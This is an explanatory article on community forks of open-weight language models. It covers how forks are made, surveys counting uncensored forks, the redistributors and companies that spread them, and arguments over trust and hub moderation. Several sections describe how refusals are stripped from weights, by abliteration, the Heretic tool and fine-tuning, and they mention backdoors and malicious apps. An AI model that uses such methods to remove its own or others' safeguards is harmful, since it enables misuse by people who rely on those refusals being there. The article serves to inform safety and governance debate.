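# Trusting community safety-tuned and uncensored forks of open-weight models

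## What a fork is and how one is made

An open-weight language model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and change it. A fork is a published model made by changing or repackaging another model's weights. Forks mostly circulate through hubs, which are public sites that host models. The largest, Hugging Face, held 1.86 million models of all kinds when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Some forks refuse fewer requests than the models they came from, and their makers call them uncensored. Others are safety-tuned, meaning their makers changed them to respond more safely. Many only combine or compress existing models. Whether a stranger's fork deserves trust depends partly on what its maker did to it and how much the user knows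 about those changes.

### Weights, checkpoints and training

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and works out which token is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers inside that calculation. NPR's Huo Jingnan compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about eight billion weights, which fill a 14.96 GiB file when stored at 16 bits each (Kurt, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, 2026). A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, and it is what a user downloads.

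Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published checkpoints from every stage. Pretraining came first, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so post-training then turned it into Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. During post-training, the model imitates good responses, then learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and finally is rewarded for answers that pass a check. Training the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, which the original developer has already paid by the time someone makes a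 fork.

Safety post-training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples for imitation and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Post-training as a whole has a large effect on refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The pretrained checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, compared with 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. A downloaded model comes with no separate filter. Its refusals arise from the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so a person who can change the weights can change the refusals.

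The word "base" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Developers often use it for a model fresh from pretraining, as in Olmo 3 Base. On a hub, a fork's base model is the published model it came from, whether or not that model had already learned to follow instructions. The hub meaning is the useful one for forks, and a fork's lineage is its chain of base models in that sense.

### Five kinds of change

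Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which determine what changes, such as how the model handles medical questions, its prose style, or how often it refuses. The usual method is LoRA, which *ALTO* (2026) describes as freezing the original weights and training a small number of new parameters. This produces an adapter, a small file that works only with the original model. The maker can also merge the adapter into the original model and publish the complete result.

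Making a fork costs little. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), on models of 4 to 8 billion weights, took just under an hour each on a single GPU, including data generation and testing. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) reports about 100 GPU-hours for a typical run on a 7-billion-weight model, including tests, but even that would cost only around $200 at the Olmo rate. The entire study in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cost $88.60 on rented consumer cards. Making a fork also takes less skill than it used to. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a coding agent that submits the training job, monitors it and publishes the result. The maker hopes that training won't change anything the new examples don't cover.

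Abliteration directly edits the weights involved in refusal, without retraining. The aim is to remove the refusals and keep everything else the same. The method grew out of work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found that one direction in a chat model's internal activity governs whether it refuses. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The edit needs little computing power, and Huo reports that it can take as little as a few minutes.

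Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one checkpoint. The simplest version is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two parents' full sets of weights, and $\alpha$ is the second parent's share. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a weight is 0.50 in the first parent and 0.20 in the second, the merged model gets 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41. Merging repeats this calculation for every weight in the file.

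The parents of a merge normally have to descend from the same model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that two networks trained separately can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them weight by weight mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning from a common ancestor preserves the order and moves the weights only a little. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of a half-and-half merge exceeds the average loss of its parents by at most $\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parents' weights and $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. This bound shrinks as the parents' weights get closer, which is why close relatives merge well.

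Merging models requires no training run, and the MergeKit toolkit implements the common methods. The maker hopes to keep the skills of both parent models, but the bound covers only the error that the loss measures. If one parent refuses harmful requests and the other complies, the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the merged model will refuse or comply.

Safety patching aims to make a finished model respond more safely while preserving most of its abilities. One method is ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples, such as the 1,000 in the published STAR-1 set. Latif and colleagues used just 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign, to patch VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B. In each round, they made 30 altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, and another AI model graded the copies' answers. They then moved the model's weights towards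 the alterations that had scored well, while an added term pulled the weights back towards their starting values.

On 200 harmful test prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% for the Qwen model that VibeThinker is based on. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, or one problem in 200. These results come from a single training run, and the same AI model graded both the training and the test. The results also don't show whether the patched model refuses more harmless requests, which a maker would want to avoid.

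Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In one of the simpler schemes that Kurt describes, the software takes the weights in blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale $s$. It divides each weight by $s$ and keeps only the nearest whole number between −8 and 7, which needs four bits. To run the model, the program multiplies that number by $s$ again. With a scale of 0.02, four weights would fare like this:

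| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Stored number | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.139 | 6.95 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 0.087 | 4.35 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.04 |

Each error is small, but there are billions of them, and the maker hopes they leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Kurt tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no retraining. A more elaborate four-bit scheme, Q4_K_M, made the file 69% smaller, and the average score over five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15. The harshest three-bit scheme lowered the score on a school mathematics test from 77.63 to 68.31. None of the five benchmarks measured refusals.

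### What a hub repository contains

A model on a hub is a folder of files, called a repository. Most of the folder is taken up by weight files, which hold either a complete model or only an adapter. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page, asks anyone who publishes an adapter to state the exact version of the base model, because the adapter is useless without it. A configuration file describes the architecture that the weights fit into. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and turns them into numbers.

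The chat template is a short script that adds text around each message before the model receives it. This text marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's answer should start. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows how Google's Gemma 4 and another model, LFM2, frame the same greeting with different markers. Because the template shapes everything the model reads, editing it can change the model's answers without changing its weights.

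The remaining parts, the licence and the model card, are meant for people to read. The licence sets the terms of use. The model card is the documentation page, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says it should cover intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. The Hugging Face course tells publishers that a card is optional, and Laufer and colleagues found one on 67% of models. The card begins with a block of structured fields. In one of these, base_model, the uploader names the fork's parent, or several parents if the fork is a merge. The hub links the models into a family tree and infers whether the fork is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader specifies it. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen were direct children of IBM's release, of which five were fine-tunes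 and the rest were quantized copies.

### From the laboratory to a laptop

In an invented example, a laboratory releases Tarn-8B-Instruct, a file of about 15 GiB. Its repository shows the laboratory's name, a licence, a long model card and safety test results.

An account called greyfox downloads the model, fine-tunes it to refuse less and uploads it as Tarn-8B-Uncensored. The name indicates the change, and the base_model field links to the laboratory's original model. The model card is two paragraphs long and doesn't include the training examples. Visitors can follow the link to the laboratory's safety tests, but those tests were run on the weights before greyfox changed them.

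Next, someone called plotmill averages the uncensored fork with a story-writing fork of the same Tarn model and publishes the merge as Tarn-8B-Evenfall. Its base_model field lists both parents. The new name omits the word "uncensored", so a visitor has to read that list to learn that one parent is uncensored.

The merge is too big for most laptops, so a redistributor (an account that repackages other people's checkpoints, usually by quantizing them) converts it to GGUF. GGUF is a common format for running quantized models on personal computers. A teaching page by VIPS lists Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and llamafile among the programs that load it. Hugging Face advises uploaders to keep quantized copies in a separate repository and link them to the original through base_model. The redistributor does both, so the new page lists Evenfall as its parent. That page is now two links away from Greyfox's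 fork and three from the laboratory.

Finally, a user downloads Tarn-8B-Evenfall-v1.0-Q4_K_M.gguf, a file of some 4.6 GiB that does not include the model's web pages. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer and usually the chat template. According to the format's specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, it can also record the author, the licence, the parent models and the person who quantized it, but these fields are optional. The general fields required in a quantized file cover the architecture and technical details of storage. Even when the optional fields are filled in, they prove little, since a standard tool in Debian's manual pages can copy a GGUF file with a new name, description or chat template, or with chosen fields removed. The user of Evenfall may see a model name and an architecture and nothing about greyfox. The laboratory cannot see what the user asks.

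### Two meanings of trust

Someone who says they trust a fork may mean that its publisher has accurately described its weights, the parent models they came from, and every change made to them. They may also mean that the fork will behave as they expect. Either can be true without the other, so an honestly labelled fork can still behave badly.

A file's identity is easiest to trust when few parties have handled the file. IBM converts its own Granite models to GGUF, and only from repositories in its official organisation, so a user of IBM's copies doesn't have to trust a redistributor. An Evenfall user depends on the people behind three accounts having told the truth, and on whatever checks of origin outsiders can make.

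Whether a user can trust a fork's behaviour depends on what they want from it. Someone who picks an uncensored fork for fiction expects it to comply, while a school would count the same compliance as a failure. Researchers often measure the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. This rate can miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It also depends on how the model is run. Latif and colleagues tested a Qwen3 checkpoint of 1.7 billion weights with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on. Unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were the same.

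## Who makes forks and how they spread

There are many real accounts like greyfox and plotmill. When Laufer and colleagues mapped Hugging Face's family trees, they found 191,072 recorded links between a model and a fine-tune made from it. About four in five of those fine-tunes were made directly from the model at the root of a tree, and the rest were made from other fine-tunes. About 6% of the total were three or more steps from the root. Counting other kinds of fork as well, a few lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than fine-tunes, and quantized copies and adapters rarely had descendants. The trees contain only the links that uploaders recorded, so the true number of forks is higher.

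Downloads on Hugging Face have shifted from companies' models towards those uploaded by individuals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's own records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. These figures show that people now commonly get models from someone other than the developer, but they cover models of every kind, including image generators, and do not separate out uncensored forks.

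### The 10a Labs survey

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of uncensored forks. The researchers searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 terms that included Chinese and Japanese equivalents. They also reviewed everything published by 15 prolific makers. The two searches produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 classified as original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges, malicious datasets or false positives.

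Removing the false positives left 12,360 repositories, well under 1% of everything on the hub. Of these, 3,471 were originals (the uploader did the uncensoring), 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets.

Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but some makers' work spreads much further. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people turned them into roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine per original.

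The survey's main weakness is its labelling. GPT-5 labelled every repository in a single pass, and the researchers did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. As a rough guide, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to judge from models' hub descriptions whether they were uncensored, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Its answers matched their reference labels for about 85% of models. GPT-5 is a stronger model and may well do better, but 10a Labs did not measure its accuracy.

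The survey also counts repositories, so two uploads of the same weights count twice. It leaves out private repositories and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope. The exact totals are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern of many makers and a few very active copiers.

### Automation and the jump in output

Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. Abliteration had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals. The first forks made with Heretic appeared in November 2025, when makers published 132 of them, more than half of that month's originals.

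The number of makers also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. People who used Heretic were more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. That leaves about 155 a month made some other way or with no recorded method, still well above the old monthly average of 89. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals carried no sign of how they were made. But output had been growing for years before Heretic existed. Lin and colleagues, who included compressed copies, found 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

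### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues used a different method and counted 11,598 uncensored models. They gathered 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and built a graph linking each model to its parent models and training datasets. Using models and datasets with known labels, they trained a classifier to infer the remaining labels from each model's description and its neighbours in the graph. The classifier could therefore identify an uncensored model with an uninformative description if its maker had trained it on a dataset of toxic answers. The researchers then ran 84 of the models the classifier had labelled uncensored and confirmed the label for all of them.

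Other counts rely on simpler searches. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by keyword. In May 2026, NPR, in a report carried by WYSU, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 under three tags for July. By September, one online catalogue listed over 15,000 abliterated models from more than 3,600 authors.

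| Count | Date | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including copies and some base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Published October 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
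| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |
| Online catalogue | September 2026 | Abliterated models, including repackaged copies | Over 15,000 |

Much of the disagreement comes from search words and definitions. A search for "roleplay" can return a storytelling model whose refusals nobody has changed, while a search by tag misses any fork whose uploader didn't use the tag. Lin and colleagues found that keyword matching alone correctly labelled only 74% of their reference models. Their definition covered any model without safeguards, so their total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J, which are not uncensored forks because their developers released them without safety training.

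Copies affect the totals even more. About 75% of the models Lin and colleagues counted were compressed versions of others, and without those their total falls to 2,951. The 10a Labs total without copies or datasets is 4,018, for a period that ended eight months later. Both studies, which used quite different methods, show that people had made a few thousand uncensored models, which others had then copied two or three times over. The smaller totals are a better guide to how many different uncensored forks exist, while the larger ones are a better guide to how many files a user might come across.

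The dates matter because the field has changed quickly. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning and 548 to abliteration. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those uncensored in other ways, according to research cited by NPR from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

### Hobbyists and repackagers

In the 10a Labs data, 61% of makers had published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts had produced 31% of the originals. Among the busiest accounts, MuXodious used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days, SicariusSicariiStuff has been fine-tuning models on data without refusals since January 2024, and Huihui-ai works mostly on Chinese models.

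Some hobbyists are frank about what they offer. Marx, who publishes abliterated models and research notes from experiments at home, tells visitors to expect "No support, no roadmap, no guarantees". That gives users fair warning that they can't count on anyone to fix faults.

Makers more often advertise their models for sexual or general-purpose use than for criminal use. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions and tags for stated uses, and a model could have several. General uncensored content was the most common, with 5,056 models, followed by sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, with 3,446. Only 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity, and 390 mentioned medical advice or anatomy. Descriptions show what makers intended, but not what people do with the models after downloading them.

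Makers tend to modify whichever popular models are available. The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributed the rise mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen family, since several of the most productive makers still worked mostly on Western models. About 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards.

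The redistributors are mostly a separate group. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 of them, and only 24% of makers also repackaged models. Three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies:

- mradermacher, which describes itself as a team, published 2,905. It runs a partly automated conversion service and takes requests in public, with about 3,000 discussions so far.
- Triangle104 published 936, choosing models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring.
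- RichardErkhov, a student developer connected with the mradermacher team, published 364. They are a small part of a collection of more than 26,000 models.

Repackaged copies of uncensored models are often made at a stranger's request or by an automated process that converts models in bulk. 10a Labs saw no sign that repackagers coordinated with the makers of those models.

Counting repositories can exaggerate how much people use GGUF copies. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the uncensored models were in GGUF format, but that full-precision and 16-bit models were the most downloaded. Twenty publishers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Download counts are also a rough measure of use, because one person may download the same model several times and Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from other hubs.

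Many forks spread to other hubs. Lin and colleagues looked for their uncensored models on five other hubs and found 3,826, or 33%, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670. Ollama's registry is another important route. Huihui-ai's page there lists 31,800 downloads for an abliterated version of Llama 3.3 and 26,900 for one of Gemma 4.

### From hubs to applications

Many people who use an uncensored fork never visit a hub, because a developer has already built the fork into an application. 10a Labs looked for such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From 44,705 candidate repositories, it identified 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents.

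The researchers classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning the developer designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 75% as having both legitimate and harmful uses. They had no class for harmless applications, so their results don't show how many there were. Most of the projects were also obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of about seven each.

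Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate in a smaller sample. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged that 14 of them, about 6%, served malicious purposes. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling rather than hacking. The reviewers considered most of the applications benign. The two studies used different definitions and covered different periods, so the gap between 6% and 25% doesn't show that misuse has increased fourfold. The 25% figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted as malicious.

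Developers seem to choose the models that are easiest to install. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic can't have caused its early stages. The Ollama registry was maturing at about that time, though timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the growth. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models that Ollama users can install with one command, powers 30% of the applications.

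Commercial websites may completely hide the fork from users. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on open uncensored models, 37 of them for explicit role-play. One of these, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged subscribers at least $19.99 a month. It offered two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", so customers couldn't tell from the menu whose forks they were using.

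### Companies that sell uncensored models

Venice.ai uses the hobbyists' work and adds to it. According to 10a Labs, the company sells access to 144 models, including mainstream products such as GPT-5.4 and openly uncensored models. It commissioned one of the uncensored models, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, from the creator of the Dolphin family. Mradermacher, Triangle104 and other community accounts then published 73 repackaged copies of it. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that used either this model or Venice's paid service. At least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on criminal forums.

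Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its standard uncensored model and $0.50 for a role-play version. It also sells a fork of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash that someone else made with Heretic. The company that sells an uncensored model therefore may not be the one that uncensored it.

Abliteration.ai is a start-up whose home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers a hosted model to businesses, including security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Customers can set their own rules for which requests the service allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates, so they control restrictions that the original developer had built into the weights. The company's model page, *abliterated-model*, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens and states that by default the company keeps no prompts or answers.

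At the end of August 2026 the company launched a larger model based on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released that month. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company's models still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports that the models help security teams but also create new opportunities for misuse.

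This market is recent. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many companies' models, in October 2025, he found one uncensored model among 529. A year later, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertised a single connection to abliterated versions of GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with automatic switching between several providers. Unless the customer picks a provider, the answer could come from any of several deployments. Unlike someone who downloads a fork, the customer doesn't have the weights and so can't inspect them.

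### Forks by organisations and safety-tuned forks

Some organisations publish forks under their own names and also use them in products. Lin and colleagues cite WhiteRabbitNeo and OpenVoid AI, which make models for offensive cybersecurity, and DreamGen, which makes them for role-play and storytelling. All three have put weights on Hugging Face. Users have the advantage of dealing with an identifiable organisation, which has a reputation and customers to lose, rather than an anonymous account.

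Safety-tuned forks have had much less attention. Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs tried to count them. Lin and colleagues collected 1,218 models whose descriptions claimed some form of safety training, but only to give their classifier examples of models with safeguards. They drew these from official organisations, whose releases include original models as well as forks, so the number is a poor measure of how many people are making other developers' models safer.

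Three well-known forks of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, were made for very different purposes. The search company Perplexity made R1 1776 to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity did not present it as a model for harmful requests, but Lin and colleagues counted it as uncensored. With 2,167 likes, it was the second most liked model on their list.

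Microsoft said it trained MAI-DS-R1 both to respond more often on topics blocked for political reasons and to produce less harmful content. It could be called an uncensored fork or a safety-tuned one, depending on which requests the user cares about.

A group of researchers in China made RealSafe-R1 solely to improve safety. They fine-tuned the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, using about 15,000 examples in which R1 reasoned about harmful requests and then refused them. They claimed that the resulting models refused more harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Perplexity and Microsoft had also claimed that their forks reasoned as well as the original.

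## Four views on whether forks deserve trust

Perplexity, Microsoft and the makers of RealSafe-R1 each vouched for their own forks of DeepSeek-R1. People disagree about how far to trust a maker's claims and who should act when those claims aren't enough. Some would leave the judgement to users, and some want hubs to refuse to host certain forks. Others want evidence that outsiders can check, or a person or company to be held accountable for harm. Several people hold more than one of these views.

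### Let users decide

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, makes the Dolphin models and has published uncensored forks since 2023. He explained why in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has given him a grant, as 404 Media reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

Hartford thinks public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, but he objects to where the refusals in open models came from. At the time, developers often trained these models on answers collected from ChatGPT, so the models picked up OpenAI's refusals along with its helpfulness. OpenAI hadn't explained all of its choices, and Hartford thought they reflected American popular culture, American law and a liberal political bias.

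He argues that no single set of values suits everyone, so each country, religion and political party should be able to have its own model. He also argues that refusals block lawful work. A novelist may need a villain who tortures people, and someone may be curious about how a bomb works without building one. Finally, he argues from ownership that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster and car do.

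His last argument, about what he calls composable alignment, is that anyone who wants to give a model their own rules needs to start with one that follows instructions but doesn't already carry someone else's. A school could then add strict limits, while a novelist could add very few. Abliteration.ai uses the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." on the home page for its commercial version of this idea, the *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*.

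One reader of Hartford's essay asked how he could identify "biased" answers in the training data, and whether removing them would just introduce a bias of his own. The objection is good because composable alignment depends on a neutral starting point. Hartford later published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a reply he had asked the model to write. He conceded that both sides had some validity but still thought his own argument was stronger.

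Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, describes safety training as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. He also claims that most of the demand for such models comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

In the May 2026 report carried by WYSU, Weidmann compared AI models to search engines and said criminals use them because they are tools. He finds it intellectually stifling that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable. He also worries that governments and large companies will keep their power permanently if only they have unrestricted models.

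Some academic work supports part of this argument. In *The other side of AI safety*, an account of their research published by the German university LMU, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that governments can use the techniques that align models with chosen values to censor and manipulate people. This warning about safety methods isn't an endorsement of uncensored forks, but it makes it harder to assume that a model's original refusals always serve the public.

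### Hubs should limit what they host

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that open-weight models were becoming almost as good as the best closed ones. He said this made the most advanced capabilities available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", Stokel-Walker reported. He later called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested that Hugging Face might need to discuss making them available to everyone.

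The case for limits is that hubs offer models with their refusals already removed to people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, even though a determined criminal can do it without help. Heretic has reduced the skill and patience required, although the largest models still need expensive hardware.

Weidmann's comparison with a search engine also has critics. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, addresses this kind of argument in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). His team compared models' answers to harmful requests with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar length of time. Of the 27 models tested, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Only two of the 27 were uncensored forks, so the result mainly shows what language models can add to a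 search and doesn't show how much more an uncensored fork adds.

Hadley also argues that a model, unlike a page of search results, can encourage someone over a long conversation. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR in the report carried by WYSU that some abliterated models respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb. He worries about how that could affect a person with no other social contact.

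何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release. That is a reason for hubs to check models early, since a takedown doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

The campaign group AI Forensics makes the most specific demand, though it concerns image tools, not language models. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated Spaces, the free demonstrations that people can run in a browser on Hugging Face. They set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture.

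Bouchaud and Semenzin want Hugging Face to moderate better. They don't oppose erotic content in general, and they say they aren't accusing the company of being the source of these tools. In August, AI Forensics added that it had built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. The argument for better moderation doesn't transfer completely to language models, because a hub can monitor a demonstration that runs on its own machines but not what someone does with a fork on a laptop.

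Deciding which forks a hub should reject is also hard. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for that. In October 2026 the hub removed one fork marketed for offensive hacking but left similar ones up. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, consider this one of the hardest problems platforms have faced, because an AI model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

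Hugging Face accepts some responsibility for the models it hosts. Its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* rejected an "all-or-nothing" approach to openness and said staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Staff could then make a high-risk model less visible, ask its owner to control access, or disable the model themselves. So Hugging Face and its critics agree that a hub should sometimes act but disagree about how often and how soon.

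### Trust only what can be checked

A fork's label can be accurate and still give a user very little information. According to Stokel-Walker, an account called Audnai reports that its abliterated version of GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. To interpret that number, a user would need to know what the requests were, how Audnai ran the model and what it counted as a refusal. Other labels are deceptive. In November 2026, a researcher found a Windows trojan in two files offered as "uncensored" models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Even an honest maker may not know everything that changed. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on an online forum, raises the question of whether uncensored forks work as well as the models they came from, which a user can't learn from the label.

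In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) say makers should prioritise disclosing a model's origins over its abilities. Makers would list the parent models, any training data written by another AI model, and any AI model whose judgements guided the training. The early forks that Hartford complained about got their refusals from ChatGPT, which wasn't their base model, so a record of base models alone would miss that source. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem.

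They also want makers to explain how a model acquired its safety behaviour, and treat benchmark scores as secondary. Finally, they want specific test results instead of general warnings of "harmful content", which users can't check. A more useful card would describe the tests and when the model failed to refuse, for example after a long conversation or during role-play.

This information can easily get lost as people copy and modify forks, just as Evenfall lost the word "uncensored" from its name. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could automatically pass information about a model's origins to its descendants, and that makers could sign their cards cryptographically. A signature can show who issued a card and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the card was true when it was issued.

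Still, makers describe their own work and have reasons to present it favourably. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend third-party audits, checks by hubs and community-run benchmarks. Hadley likewise wants subject specialists to design and publish safety tests, so that others can compare models and criticise the methods.

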